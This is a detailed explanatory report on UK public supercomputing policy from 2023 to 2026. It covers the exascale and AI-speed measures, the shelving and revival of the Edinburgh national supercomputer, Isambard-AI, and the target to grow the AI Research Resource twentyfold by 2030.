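# UK public compute policy from the 2023 review to the compute roadmap

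## Exascale and AI computing: what the 2023 review asked for

Compute is the processing power used to run scientific simulations and to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Public compute is the part that the state pays for and shares among researchers, firms and public bodies. In the United Kingdom it is mostly a handful of supercomputers at universities. Since 2023 three prime ministers, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, have overseen plans to build more. Sunak's government promised about £900 million in March 2023. Starmer's government cancelled the largest project in August 2024 and revived it the following year. Politicians and universities use the same word, exaflop, for two very different computing speeds.

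### Two measures of speed

A supercomputer is a collection of computers, called nodes, connected by links fast enough for them all to work on one problem at once. In weather forecasting, for example, programmers divide the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and give each node a share of them. Each node calculates how pressure, temperature and wind will change in its boxes over the next few minutes, swaps results with neighbouring nodes, and then repeats the calculation for the few minutes after that. Using smaller boxes improves the forecast but requires a bigger machine.

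A floating-point operation is a calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in which the machine stores the numbers to a limited number of digits. A machine's speed in "flops" is the number of these operations it does per second. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second and an exaflop is 10^18. The unit does not specify how many digits the numbers have. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, a 16-bit number about three, and an 8-bit number roughly one. Shorter numbers need less memory and circuitry, so the same chip can process many more of them per second.

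Most simulations cannot use numbers stored in few bits, because each step starts from the result of the last and rounding errors can build up until the answer is worthless. Extra rounding does little harm in AI training, where a model learns through many small corrections to its internal numbers, each already a rough estimate from a sample of the data. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, write that simulations in physics, chemistry and biology need 64-bit accuracy for most of their data, while machine learning achieves the desired results at 32 bits and, increasingly, below that.

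The usual test of 64-bit speed is High Performance Linpack, in which a machine solves a very large set of simultaneous equations. Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and the speed is that count divided by the time taken. TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers that uses this test, lists a run on the University of Bristol's Isambard-AI with n just under 10.4 million, which requires about 7.5 × 10^20 operations. At the listed speed of 216.5 petaflops, the run must have taken a little under an hour.

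Isambard-AI shows the gap between the two measures well, since figures exist for both. *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (University of Bristol, 2025) gives the 8-bit speed.

| Isambard-AI's speed | Figure |
|---|---|
| 64-bit, timed on Linpack | 216.5 petaflops, or 0.22 exaflops |
| 64-bit, theoretical peak | 278.6 petaflops, or 0.28 exaflops |
| 8-bit, for AI work | over 21 exaflops |

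The 8-bit figure is about 97 times the 64-bit speed measured by Linpack and about 75 times the theoretical 64-bit peak. The comparison with the peak is probably fairer, because the 8-bit figure is a specification rather than a Linpack result.

Strictly, an exascale machine performs at least 10^18 high-precision operations a second, which in practice means an exaflop on Linpack. Speeds at lower precision are better called AI exaFLOPS. Isambard-AI delivers 21 AI exaFLOPS but is only about a fifth of an exascale machine by the strict measure. Its designers, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024), class it as "pre-Exascale" in *Isambard-AI*. The ratio between the two measures depends on the chip, and it is changing. Isambard-AI uses Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Dongarra and Luszczek point out that the next generation, Blackwell, is slower at 64-bit work. A government that buys the newest AI hardware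 may therefore gain AI exaFLOPS but lose simulation speed for the same money. In November 2026 TOP500 (2026) counted five exascale machines, none of them British. The fastest was LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflops.

### Who decides

The Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time in spending reviews. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made compute policy from its creation in February 2023 until its abolition in July 2026. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, pays for the national supercomputers and manages the projects to buy them. Universities house and run the machines. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, has the national supercomputer, ARCHER2, and the universities of Bristol and Cambridge have the AI supercomputers. After announcing a new supercomputer, a science secretary still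 needs Treasury funding and a university with enough spare electricity to run it.

The people in these posts changed often:

- Prime ministers: Boris Johnson until September 2022, Liz Truss until October 2022, Rishi Sunak until July 2024, Keir Starmer until 2026, then Andy Burnham.
- Chancellors at the main decisions: Rishi Sunak until July 2022, Jeremy Hunt from October 2022 to July 2024, Rachel Reeves from July 2024.
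- Ministers responsible for compute: Nadine Dorries, as digital secretary, until September 2022; Michelle Donelan, as digital secretary and from February 2023 as science secretary, until July 2024; Peter Kyle until September 2025; then Liz Kendall.
- Advisers: Patrick Vallance, chief scientific adviser until 2023 and science minister from July 2024; Zoubin Ghahramani, who led the compute review of 2022 and 2023; Matt Clifford, whose AI plan the government published in January 2025.

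### The Future of Compute Review

Vallance's office had already published a report on large-scale computing in 2021. Its main recommendation was that a team inside government should take responsibility for the policy, which suggests there was little policy at the time. Sunak, then chancellor, launched a fuller review on 13 June 2022. The UK Government's *Chancellor launches review of UK’s advanced computing at London Tech Week* gives the review's goals: to establish what compute the country would need over ten years, to find cost-effective ways for researchers and industry to get it, and to work out compute's place in the plan to make Britain a "science superpower".

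Ghahramani, who led the review, was a professor of information engineering at Cambridge and a vice president of research at Google. In September 2022 the government added four panel members: Anne Trefethen of Oxford, Graham Spittle of Edinburgh, Shaheen Sayed of the consultancy Accenture and Sue Daley of the trade body techUK. The panel had direct experience of the field, and some of its members' employers had a stake in its recommendations, since Google sells cloud computing and Edinburgh ran the national supercomputer.

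The UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* came out on 6 March 2023. According to the panel, Britain had 1.3% of the world's compute capacity in November 2022 and no machine among the 25 fastest. Britain's ARCHER2 ranked 28th, at about 20 petaflops. The American machine Frontier, which had just become the first exascale system on the TOP500 list, was 56 times as powerful. Britain had fallen from joint second with Japan in 2005, behind the United States, to tenth in 2022.

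The shortage was worse for AI. Researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the standard accelerator (a processor that does AI arithmetic far faster than an ordinary one). Italy's Leonardo had about 14,000, though it shared them with other sciences, and Meta had used 21,400 for its own models. The review describes how a team from Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind found a way to solve the basic equation of quantum chemistry with neural networks. The team used 850,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one such chip) on a German supercomputer because no public machine in Britain was big enough.

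The evidence of unmet need is patchier. ARCHER2 had averaged 88% use since its launch, and anything over 80% is near the practical maximum. Users of DiRAC, a network of machines for theoretical physics, asked for far more time than it had, and Cambridge's CSD3 had allocated all its time six months ahead. But these figures came from the directors of the facilities, who had an interest in larger ones, and the panel conceded that public facilities do not routinely collect data on the bids they turn down. It called the evidence that a lack of chips was driving AI researchers abroad "anecdotal", and found that most businesses using compute did not need exascale. There is solid evidence that British machines were small and full, but how much more capacity the country needed was largely a judgement. UKRI estimated that its immediate science goals required ten to a hundred times existing capacity,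 which is too wide a range to determine how large a machine should be.

The panel made ten recommendations. Several, on skills, security, sustainability and international partners, carry few numbers. Those with firm dates or quantities were these:

| Recommendation | Quantity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource | at least 3,000 top-specification accelerators | summer 2023 |
| Exascale, first phase | at least 250 petaflops | launch in 2023 |
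| Exascale, second phase | at least 1 exaflop | by 2026, within two years of the first phase |
| Ten-year vision for compute | | 2023 |
| Roadmap for carrying it out | | spring 2024 |
| National coordinating body | | 2024 |

The panel cited the cost of exascale machines abroad. Frontier had cost about $600 million, and Jupiter, which was planned in Germany, had a budget of €500 million. The panel also noted that UKRI intended to have an exascale system by 2025 but that nobody had funded it.

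### Why two kinds of machine

Numerical precision is part of the reason. Simulation codes were developed for general-purpose processors and 64-bit numbers, while AI research developed on accelerators using numbers with fewer bits. The two groups also work differently. People who run simulations typically submit a job to a queue and wait, whereas AI researchers, as McIntosh-Smith and colleagues explain, are used to the cloud and expect to work interactively through a browser.

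Timing probably mattered more. Suppliers told the panel that an exascale system would take around 18 months from contract to operation, and many British codes would need rewriting before they could use one. Mark Parsons of EPCC, who directed the exascale project, explained the difficulty in a later briefing, *The UK Exascale Project Summary* (Parsons, 2023). Reaching an exaflop within the power limit required about 24,000 accelerators, and ARCHER2 had none. The plan therefore had two phases, starting with a smaller machine on which researchers could adapt their software. AI researchers needed no such preparation and could make full use of 3,000 accelerators straight away. The panel suggested renting commercial cloud capacity if building took too long.

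The figure of 3,000 made rough sense given what earlier models had needed. French researchers had trained BLOOM, an open language model, on 384 A100s over four months, and a Chinese team had trained GLM-130B on 768 in just over two months. Three thousand could support three or four 768-GPU projects at once, or one more ambitious project alongside small experiments. It would not match the capacity of the companies, and the panel itself cited a suggestion from the AI company Anthropic that the American public sector would need in the order of 100,000.

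The panel did not intend the division to be permanent. Ghahramani's covering letter described AI, simulation and cloud computing as converging, and the panel wanted AI to be a "first-class use case" on the exascale machine too. Chip design has since moved partly away from that convergence. If new accelerators give up 64-bit speed for AI speed, a single machine serves AI and simulation users less well than it would have in 2023, and the case for a separate simulation machine is stronger than the one the panel made.

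### The Budget's answer

Hunt replied within days. The March 2023 Budget said the government would invest "in the region of £900 million" in an exascale supercomputer and a new AI Research Resource, starting that year, but did not split the sum between them. The investment was "subject to the usual business case processes", so the exascale machine still needed approval. Its sponsors had to show the Treasury, in a document called a business case, that it was affordable and worth the money. Such approval can take a long time or never come.

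The condition soon went unmentioned. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government*, which adapts a DSIT text, reports that the chancellor confirmed about £900 million for "a new exascale supercomputer", but mentions neither the business case nor the AI machines' share. Ministers later chose Edinburgh as the exascale site, but their successors cancelled that half of the promise.

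The AI half moved fast. Bristol proposed a 3,000-chip machine in mid-July 2023. DSIT held its first call with the university on 18 August and, after a few weeks of talks, asked for the largest system that Bristol's 5-megawatt electricity supply could support, as McIntosh-Smith and colleagues recount. That came to 5,448 chips. Kyle opened the full machine, which cost £225 million, in July 2025, according to insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025). This was two years after the panel's date, though a first phase of 168 chips had taken early users in 2024. The full machine had nearly twice as many accelerators as the panel had asked for. Although the government had ordered it for AI, its Linpack performance came close to the 250 petaflops that the panel had wanted as the first phase of exascale.

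### The objection about governance

The review dealt with the supply of compute and said very little about how people might use it. In *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and three co-authors (Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Girish Sastry of OpenAI) called this a missed opportunity. All five welcomed the AI Research Resource, which several of them had argued for in evidence to the panel. But they considered compute a good place to apply oversight, because the most capable and least predictable AI systems depend on very large amounts of it. Unlike data, algorithms or talent, compute is controlled by a few organisations, easy to measure and hard to copy.

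They made four proposals. Users of the public AI machines who wanted more compute should have to show that they would use it responsibly, or accept outside scrutiny. Companies should report training runs above a very high threshold, and perhaps one day need a licence for them. Firms that sell very large amounts of compute should check who their customers are, as banks do. And the AI Research Resource should offer academics access to the leading companies' finished models as well as processing power, since studying those models is one of the main reasons academics would want the compute.

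In one paragraph, the panel acknowledged that "compute-intensive applications of AI pose novel risks" and suggested that the government could support research into ways of monitoring and verifying how developers use compute to train advanced systems. But it said only that the government "may wish to consider" oversight, and none of its ten recommendations takes this up. Sunak had asked the panel about need, cost and scientific standing, so it had reason to leave out reporting rules and customer checks for private firms, which are regulation and lay well outside that brief. That reason does not apply to the proposals about access to the public machines, which concern the facility the panel was designing. The panel had also received evidence from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) recommending controlled access to AI systems.

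Research on AI safety and trustworthiness became one of the AI Research Resource's priorities. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues attribute this to the government's announcement of Isambard-AI shortly before Sunak's international AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The priority favoured safety researchers but did not require other users to show that their work was safe.

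## A funded pledge: the Edinburgh supercomputer, 2023 to 2026

The March 2023 Budget promised an exascale supercomputer, subject to the usual business case. A public project of this size goes through four stages. Ministers announce it. Officials write a business case, which UKRI must approve, as must the science department and the Treasury if the sum is large. The Treasury puts money for the project into a department's budget for particular years. Finally, the buyer signs a contract with a supplier. A pledge is funded at the third stage, but ministers can still withdraw without owing a supplier anything until the buyer signs a contract. The stages can come in a different order, as they did at Edinburgh.

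| Date | Announcement | Business case | Budget | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Donelan picks Edinburgh | not approved | in dispute | none |
| August 2024 | Labour shelves the machine | not approved | none, according to DSIT | none |
| June 2025 | Reeves revives it under a new name | not approved | up to £750 million | none |
| December 2026 | still in force | far enough along for a tender | £750 million | bidding under way |

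### Choosing the site

Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, chose Edinburgh for the supercomputer in October 2023. EPCC's *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing* (2023) called the city the "preferred location", a fairly weak commitment by the government. The machine was to be 50 times faster than any in the country, roughly the ratio of one exaflop to ARCHER2's 19.5 petaflops.

Donelan spoke as though the money was in hand, calling the machine "part of our £900m investment" in computing in a statement carried in Sifted's *Edinburgh to host next generation supercomputer in AI safety push*. But the paperwork was well behind the announcement. The National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) reports that UKRI and an earlier department had commissioned a business case for an exascale system but not approved it, and that DSIT and UKRI had to develop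 a new proposal after the 2023 review. People in Edinburgh knew that the project "wasn't nailed down" but thought it would probably go ahead, John Womersley, a special adviser at the university, said in Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024).

### What Labour shelved

Labour won the general election of July 2024. Within a month Rachel Reeves, the new chancellor, said that the Conservatives had left a £22 billion hole in the public finances. At the start of August, BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* broke the news that the government had shelved £1.3 billion of computing funding. This consisted of £800 million for the Edinburgh machine and £500 million of extra money for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the shared AI supercomputers at Bristol and Cambridge. A further £300 million for AIRR survived. The Herald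 reported DSIT's explanation that this money was already in place and had been distributed.

By then the university had spent £31 million on a new wing to house the machine, and its principal urgently sought a meeting with Peter Kyle, the science secretary. The businessman Chris van der Kuyl called the decision "idiotic". Sue Daley of techUK, who had sat on the 2023 review panel, was more measured and asked for new proposals to come quickly.

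Public Finance's *Treasury cancels £1bn AI investment* (2024) reports that the 2023 Budget allocated £800 million to Edinburgh, but the Budget gave a single figure of about £900 million for the exascale machine and AIRR together. Labour shelved £800 million and kept £300 million, a total of £1.1 billion, which is more than the Budget figure. Ministers must have added to the total after March 2023 or drawn some of it from elsewhere.

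### Was it unfunded?

Kyle made his case to peers on 5 November 2024, in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). It can be set out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. A project exists only once the Treasury has allocated money to it.
2. The Treasury had allocated none to the Edinburgh machine.
3. So Kyle had not cancelled anything, because "the programme did not exist in the first place".

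Kyle said nobody had been able to show him "a single piece of paper with DSIT written on the top" confirming the claim about the money. He described three options: take the £1.3 billion from the rest of his budget, keep talking about the project as if it had money ("smoke and mirrors"), or look for new money, which was not there.

Andrew Griffith, the Conservative science spokesman, gave three replies that August that are hard to reconcile. On X he wrote that the exascale computer had benefited from the rise in research spending to £20 billion for 2024/25. He told the BBC that officials had been expecting DSIT to underspend that year. He told the Financial Times, in remarks that The Herald repeated, that "unfunded" was a "misrepresentation", since the plan had always been to account for the investment in the autumn 2024 Budget. If the money was due in the autumn, DSIT was right that it did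 not have it in August. The replies are consistent only if the preparatory work had a budget and construction did not, which may be what Griffith meant. An underspend would not have helped much in either case, because it would have freed money for only one year and the machine needed funding for several.

The timing of departmental budgets explains much of this. They ran only to March 2025, and the university expected to start installing the first phase during 2025, so most of the bill would have fallen in years for which no department had a budget yet. Griffith's account of the timing is believable, because a government that fully meant to build the machine might still have allocated nothing for construction by the summer of 2024. On that account, though, the £800 million was only an intention, and the ministers who held it then lost an election.

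Kyle was very probably right that the money had not been allocated. A Treasury settlement listing the project would prove otherwise, but Griffith cited none. The closest thing to independent evidence came later, from the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. It found that reviews had recommended a step up in computing since 2020, but that DSIT and its predecessors did not fund it until 2025. Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, also told MPs that there had not been enough "fiscal headroom" when UKRI brought its business case forward (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Chapman took the job only in August 2025, so his account was second-hand, but it agrees with the auditors' finding.

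The £300 million that AIRR kept supports the same conclusion. Kyle kept what had reached a budget, rather than simply cancelling whatever the Conservatives had announced. The public could have learned little about which projects had budgets from the announcements, since Donelan's "£900m investment" covered both Bristol's machine, which had money, and Edinburgh's, which did not.

Kyle's other premise, that a project without an allocation does not exist, is much weaker. Edinburgh had a building, a site decision and officials working on the case. Some of the university's commitment predated the pledge. EPCC (2026) dates Computer Room 4, where the new machine will stand, and a large new power supply to December 2020. In September 2024 UKRI described the exascale project as "paused, not cancelled", which implies that it existed. The auditors wrote that the government cancelled the proposal because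 of "short-term affordability challenges".

The October 2024 Budget raised DSIT's research budget by 8.5% in real terms. A week later, Kyle told the peers that he first wanted to understand the country's computing needs as they stood in 2024. That was a reasonable position for a new minister, but it was also a choice to leave Edinburgh without money for the time being. Although the pledge had no budget, Kyle ended a plan that others had been relying on. Labour and the Conservatives argued over whether the money had been allocated, a dispute that Salmon (2026) describes as "protracted" in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*.

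### The objection that it was the wrong machine

An unnamed senior government figure gave a reason unrelated to the budget, telling the Financial Times that the Edinburgh machine made "little strategic sense" because it was meant for traditional work such as scientific simulation and not for AI. This objection would apply even if the Treasury had paid for the machine, and it fits poorly with Kyle's statement to the peers that he had not cut the programme out of dislike.

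This is not a strong argument, because it does not explain why Labour also shelved £500 million of AIRR money in the same week, all of it for AI. The Edinburgh design was not outdated either, since the 2023 plan relied on accelerators, as AI developers do. According to the official announcement, which Wired-Gov reprinted, the machine would also support research into AI safety.

Peter Coveney, who simulates blood flow on supercomputers at University College London, and Roger Highfield of the Science Museum objected to the division between AI and simulation in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (2024). They argued that graphics processors (GPUs, the most common accelerators) are as important for simulation as for AI, and that some simulations already ran on more than 40,000 of them. They complained that policymakers had kept simulation researchers at arm's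 length from Bristol's Isambard-AI, although the machine would have suited their work. They compared this to letting AI researchers use the James Webb Space Telescope while keeping astronomers out.

The newest accelerators' slower high-precision arithmetic weakens their point somewhat, but it hardly supports the government source, who wanted less simulation hardware.

Womersley regretted the cancellation but raised a better objection to an exascale machine. He said that for every problem that needs the whole computer, ten need a tenth of its power and a hundred need a hundredth. A country that spends too much on one very fast machine may leave most of its researchers short of computing power. Whether £800 million was too much depends on how many British projects could have used the full machine, and the 2023 panel had little data on that.

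### Stop and go

Coveney and Highfield complained mainly about poor planning. The United States, Germany, China and Japan had prepared for exascale computing for more than a decade, while British ministers announced machines and then dropped them. They had suspected from the start that there was no money. They wanted a decades-long plan for software and trained staff as well as hardware, and did not want another review.

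Coveney has an obvious interest in large simulation machines, but the findings of the National Audit Office, which has no such interest, largely support him. Government reviews in 2021 and 2023 both called for a published plan for replacing old systems, and none appeared until July 2025. The Conservatives, who were in office when the first business case failed, are partly responsible for that delay.

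Delays are unusually harmful for supercomputers, which need replacing after about five years and fall behind newer machines from the day they open. ARCHER2 should have opened in May 2020, when it would have been the 13th fastest in the world. Problems with new hardware and software delayed it by 18 months, and it opened in 22nd place. By the time of the auditors' report in March 2026, it had fallen to 88th.

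### Reeves's £750 million

On 29 May 2025 the project still had no money. In slides for a talk that day, Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, listed "no news" on exascale and noted that the government had extended ARCHER2 to November 2026 (Parsons, 2025). According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Event summary*, he told the audience that Britain was not going to have an exascale system and would have a "next national supercomputer" instead.

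Reeves funded it within weeks, when her June spending review gave Edinburgh up to £750 million. Two changes since the previous summer probably made this easier. The October 2024 Budget had loosened the government's fiscal rules for infrastructure investment, and the spending review allocated money for new budget years, which the project had lacked all along.

In 2025 the Treasury set the money aside while officials were still working on the business case. In October 2025 UKRI (2025) told suppliers that the date of the tender, the formal invitation to bid, still depended on DSIT and the Treasury approving the case. In 2023, by contrast, ministers had announced a machine subject to a business case and with no identified budget. Setting the money aside first is much safer for a university, though the words "up to" left room for a smaller machine.

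| | Exascale plan of 2023 | Next National Supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £800 million | up to £750 million, including five years' running costs and contingency |
| Purpose | simulation, plus AI and AI safety research | modelling, simulation and AI |
| Design | about 24,000 accelerators, in two phases | large GPU-based system, details to come from the winning bid |
| Speed | 1 exaflop | no fixed target |
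| Date | first phase from 2025 | switched on in December 2027, open to users in early 2028 |

The purpose and broad design hardly changed, which suggests that the argument about AI did not persuade the people who eventually paid. The costs also look similar, but it is unclear what the £800 million would have covered. UKRI expected to spend less than half of the new sum, £300 million to £330 million including VAT, on the computer itself. Running costs are a large part of the rest, since the new system could use up to eight times as much electricity as ARCHER2.

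The government has dropped the exascale target. DSIT announced the award in *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*, promising a machine that would "vastly exceed" ARCHER2, with its size to depend on value for money and users' needs. The auditors expect exascale performance only in the best case. When an MP asked in June 2026 where the machine would rank in the world, Chapman said he could not tell until UKRI had bought the hardware, but "it will be in the top 50". Five machines had passed an exaflop by November 2026, so a machine could rank in the top 50 and still fall far short of the exascale target Donelan set.

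### Buying and building it

UKRI will own the computer and EPCC will run it. The timetable has already slipped. UKRI had planned to publish the tender on 4 February 2026 and start the contract that September, and EPCC (2025) hoped to have the system working by the middle of 2027. UKRI did not launch the procurement until the end of July 2026. EPCC now expects a winning bidder to be chosen in early 2027 and the service to start in the first quarter of 2028.

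EPCC is helping to buy a national machine for the first time, with Parsons chairing the group that is choosing the supplier. He hopes EPCC's involvement will shorten the usual gap between installation and full service. He also sees one benefit in the delay, because researchers have used the time to adapt many common simulation codes to GPUs, and several important ones should run from the first day. But ARCHER2 lost 18 months, so any opening date for new hardware is uncertain, and no contract had been signed by early December 2026.

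The building is further along. Contractors are increasing the power capacity of Computer Room 4 from 6 megawatts to 30, of which 24 will feed the supercomputer. For comparison, Parsons notes that Edinburgh Airport uses about 1.7 megawatts on average. Cooling and electrical equipment take up about 70% of the building. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, signed the last beam of the steel frame in September 2026, as EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reports.

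The university took a risk by paying for a 30-megawatt grid connection before the government had budgeted for the supercomputer. A new connection can take several years, and the National Audit Office concluded that the machine could be switched on in 2027 only because the university had already paid for one. Without that earlier spending, Reeves's £750 million would have bought a computer without the grid connection needed to run it.

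### The gap after ARCHER2

ARCHER2 closed before its replacement was ready. Its closing notice (ARCHER2, 2026) set the end of access at 5 p.m. on Friday 20 November 2026, and users had to move their data off its main file systems before then. The auditors estimated a gap of at least 13 months between the closure and the replacement being switched on. In EPCC's autumn newsletter, Parsons described UKRI's decision to close the service so early as inexplicable.

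UKRI says users will not notice a gap. Chapman told the Public Accounts Committee that UKRI had been paying for smaller systems around the country, and that from November these would together offer more computing power than ARCHER2. One of them, Mary Coombs at the Daresbury laboratory in Cheshire, runs at 24.4 petaflops, compared with ARCHER2's 19.5. UKRI has told some ARCHER2 project teams that they will move to the new systems.

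This explains why closing ARCHER2 might do little harm, but not why UKRI closed it. The most likely reason is its age. The machine had just completed five years, and the National Audit Office notes that suppliers become unwilling to support systems older than that. Yet EPCC, which ran the machine and knew its condition, evidently thought it could have continued.

Chapman's figures are a fair measure of total capacity, but ARCHER2 could also run jobs too demanding for any other British system. EPCC gave these jobs priority in the machine's last years, and several smaller machines cannot always replace one large one. Mary Coombs may be big enough for many of these jobs. ARCHER2 had no accelerators, though, so some of its users may have to rewrite their software before they can use their next system.

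Alexandra Jones of DSIT added that British researchers could also apply to use Europe's largest supercomputers, including the exascale machine Jupiter in Germany, through the EuroHPC programme, which Britain had joined late. Womersley had explained in 2024 that Britain stayed out of the programme because a computer of its own would guarantee British researchers access to the whole machine, even if it was less advanced than the European one.

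## Twentyfold growth: Matt Clifford's target and how to count it

In January 2025, five months after shelving £500 million for AIRR, Starmer's government agreed to make it at least twenty times larger by 2030. The target came from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. From 2022 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, made him one of the two representatives who prepared the AI Safety Summit.

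Kyle commissioned Clifford's plan within days of the July 2024 election. Starmer made Clifford his adviser on AI opportunities when the plan came out. Clifford left that post at the end of July 2025, the same month DSIT first gave a figure for his target.

### What Clifford asked for and what ministers accepted

DSIT published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025. The first six of its 50 recommendations concern computing infrastructure. In the second, Clifford urged ministers to expand AIRR's capacity "by at least 20x by 2030 - starting within 6 months". He wanted AIRR to be able to train several AI models a year and to keep its research capability up to date. He thought Britain had to "run to stand still" because he expected AI's computing needs to keep rising.

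Clifford expected the bill to rise much less than capacity. He assumed in a footnote that by 2030 each pound spent on chips would buy eight times as much computing, for a quarter of the power. At those prices, twenty times the capacity would cost two and a half times as much.

Clifford also argued that "spreading large amounts of compute thinly will have little impact", and wanted programme directors with "significant autonomy" to give large shares of it to a few projects of national importance. His models were DARPA, the American defence research agency, and ARIA, which he chaired. He wanted the government to offer researchers and start-ups valuable data sets together with computing time, and to decide case by case whether to subsidise users or charge them the cost. He left simulation machines out of his review, but considered the case for an exascale machine well established and asked ministers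 to settle the matter as soon as possible. Ministers funded the Edinburgh supercomputer five months later.

In DSIT's response, published the same day, ministers agreed to all six recommendations but did not commit to everything Clifford had asked for. He wanted a long-term plan with a ten-year investment commitment, and they promised a ten-year roadmap without committing ten years of funding. On programme directors, they promised plans for allocating compute to national missions but did not commit to appointing anyone. Their most concrete promise was a new supercomputing facility that would at least double AIRR's capacity, with a site and suppliers chosen during 2025.

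### The case for a larger AIRR

Clifford makes four claims, each weaker than the one before: progress in AI depends on compute, British researchers have too little of it, the state should supply more, and twenty times as much is about right.

Clifford illustrated the importance of compute by noting that developers trained the leading models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019. But a larger AIRR will not produce proportionately more research if scientists lack data, software or trained staff. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* calls the expansion a huge opportunity for British science but says its impact depends partly on the wider research system. Clifford would probably have agreed, since many of his other recommendations deal with data and skills.

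Clifford's evidence of a shortage was weaker. The 2023 panel had documented one, but by January 2025 Bristol was installing more than 5,000 new chips, and nobody yet knew whether researchers would use them all. According to Salmon, an evaluation by the consultants London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users at first, and that signs of constraint appeared only as the government allocated more computing time. Clifford was therefore predicting a shortage, and his prediction now seems to be coming true.

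Even if researchers need more compute, the state could give them money to rent it. Private companies announced more than £25 billion of investment in British data centres in Labour's first six months. Clifford argued that a government that controls its own machines can direct them quickly to national priorities and keep critical services running if the market fails. That is a good reason to have some public capacity, but it does not show how much the state should buy rather than rent.

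Clifford's business interests created a conflict. Entrepreneur First backs young technology companies, and start-ups were among those he wanted to supply with cheap computing time. The conflict probably did not decide the recommendation, since others had asked for a large expansion before him and the choice was up to ministers.

Clifford published no calculation for the twentyfold target. His footnote assumes that computing requirements grow fourfold a year, which means twentyfold in a little over two years and about a thousandfold in five. At that rate, a twentyfold expansion by 2030 would leave AIRR much further behind those requirements than when it started. Forecasts of ordinary British demand are lower, with the consultancy Technopolis expecting roughly thirtyfold growth by 2031. Twentyfold is a defensible guess at what a medium-sized country might need and could afford, but it does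 not follow from Clifford's own assumptions.

### From 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS

The January plan gave no starting figure, and neither did DSIT's *Expanding the AI Research Resource* (2025), which asked industry that March for ideas on meeting the target. In July, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) put AIRR's 2025 capacity at 21 AI exaFLOPS, and in it ministers promised over £1 billion to raise that to 420 by 2030.

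The figure of 21 AI exaFLOPS already includes Isambard-AI, which opened that month and whose 8-bit speed accounts for all of it. Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*. Based on Intel's specifications, those chips provide roughly 1 to 2 AI exaFLOPS, depending on the number format, so DSIT either left Dawn out or its contribution disappeared in rounding.

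What Clifford meant in January is less clear. The government's response and a UKRI call for early users that month treated AIRR as Isambard-AI and Dawn together, although both machines were still in testing and Isambard-AI had only its first 168 chips available. If Clifford was counting the machines the government had already ordered, the roadmap kept his baseline. If he was counting only what worked at the time, AIRR started at about 2 AI exaFLOPS and the target was about 40, so Isambard-AI would have taken AIRR more than halfway to the target on opening day. DSIT deserves some credit for choosing the much harder version.

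The deadline, "by 2030", is also slightly vague. If it means the end of 2030, AIRR has to grow by about 72% a year over the five and a half years from July 2025 (20^(1/5.5) ≈ 1.72), doubling roughly every 15 months. If it means the start of 2030, AIRR has to grow by about 95% a year. DSIT's response to Clifford gave a delivery period running into the 2030/31 financial year, so ministers probably meant the later date.

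AI companies' compute has been growing faster than either rate. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used for the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Installed capacity is a fairer comparison for AIRR, and in early 2025 Epoch estimated that the computing power of Nvidia's chips worldwide was growing about 2.3-fold a year.

### What the unit leaves out

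A machine's AI exaFLOPS figure depends on how its speed is counted. Dividing 21 exaFLOPS among Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips gives about 3.9 petaflops each. Nvidia lists roughly that speed for the chip, but assumes that two of every four numbers in a model are zeros, which the chip can skip. Most developers do not train models that way, and without the zeros the chip is half as fast, so Isambard-AI's top speed for ordinary 8-bit work is nearer 11 exaFLOPS than 21. This does not affect the twentyfold ratio if DSIT counts later machines the same way.

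The number of bits is a bigger problem. DSIT did not specify a precision in the roadmap. Isambard-AI's figure is for 8-bit numbers, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips can also work with 4-bit numbers, which have only sixteen possible values, at twice the speed. Nvidia's listed speeds, all with the favourable assumption about zeros, give these totals:

| Chip and number format | Listed speed per chip | Chips needed for 420 AI exaFLOPS |
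|---|---|---|
| Hopper (as in Isambard-AI), 8-bit | about 4 petaflops | about 106,000 |
| Blackwell, 8-bit | about 10 petaflops | 42,000 |
| Blackwell, 4-bit | about 20 petaflops | 21,000 |

A government with 21,000 Blackwell chips could announce that it had met the target, but it would be only halfway to it by the measure it used for Isambard-AI. Some of the gain from newer chips is real, since a Blackwell chip does far more 8-bit work than a Hopper chip. Switching to 4-bit numbers helps only users whose models still work at that precision, which is common when running finished models but much less so when training new ones.

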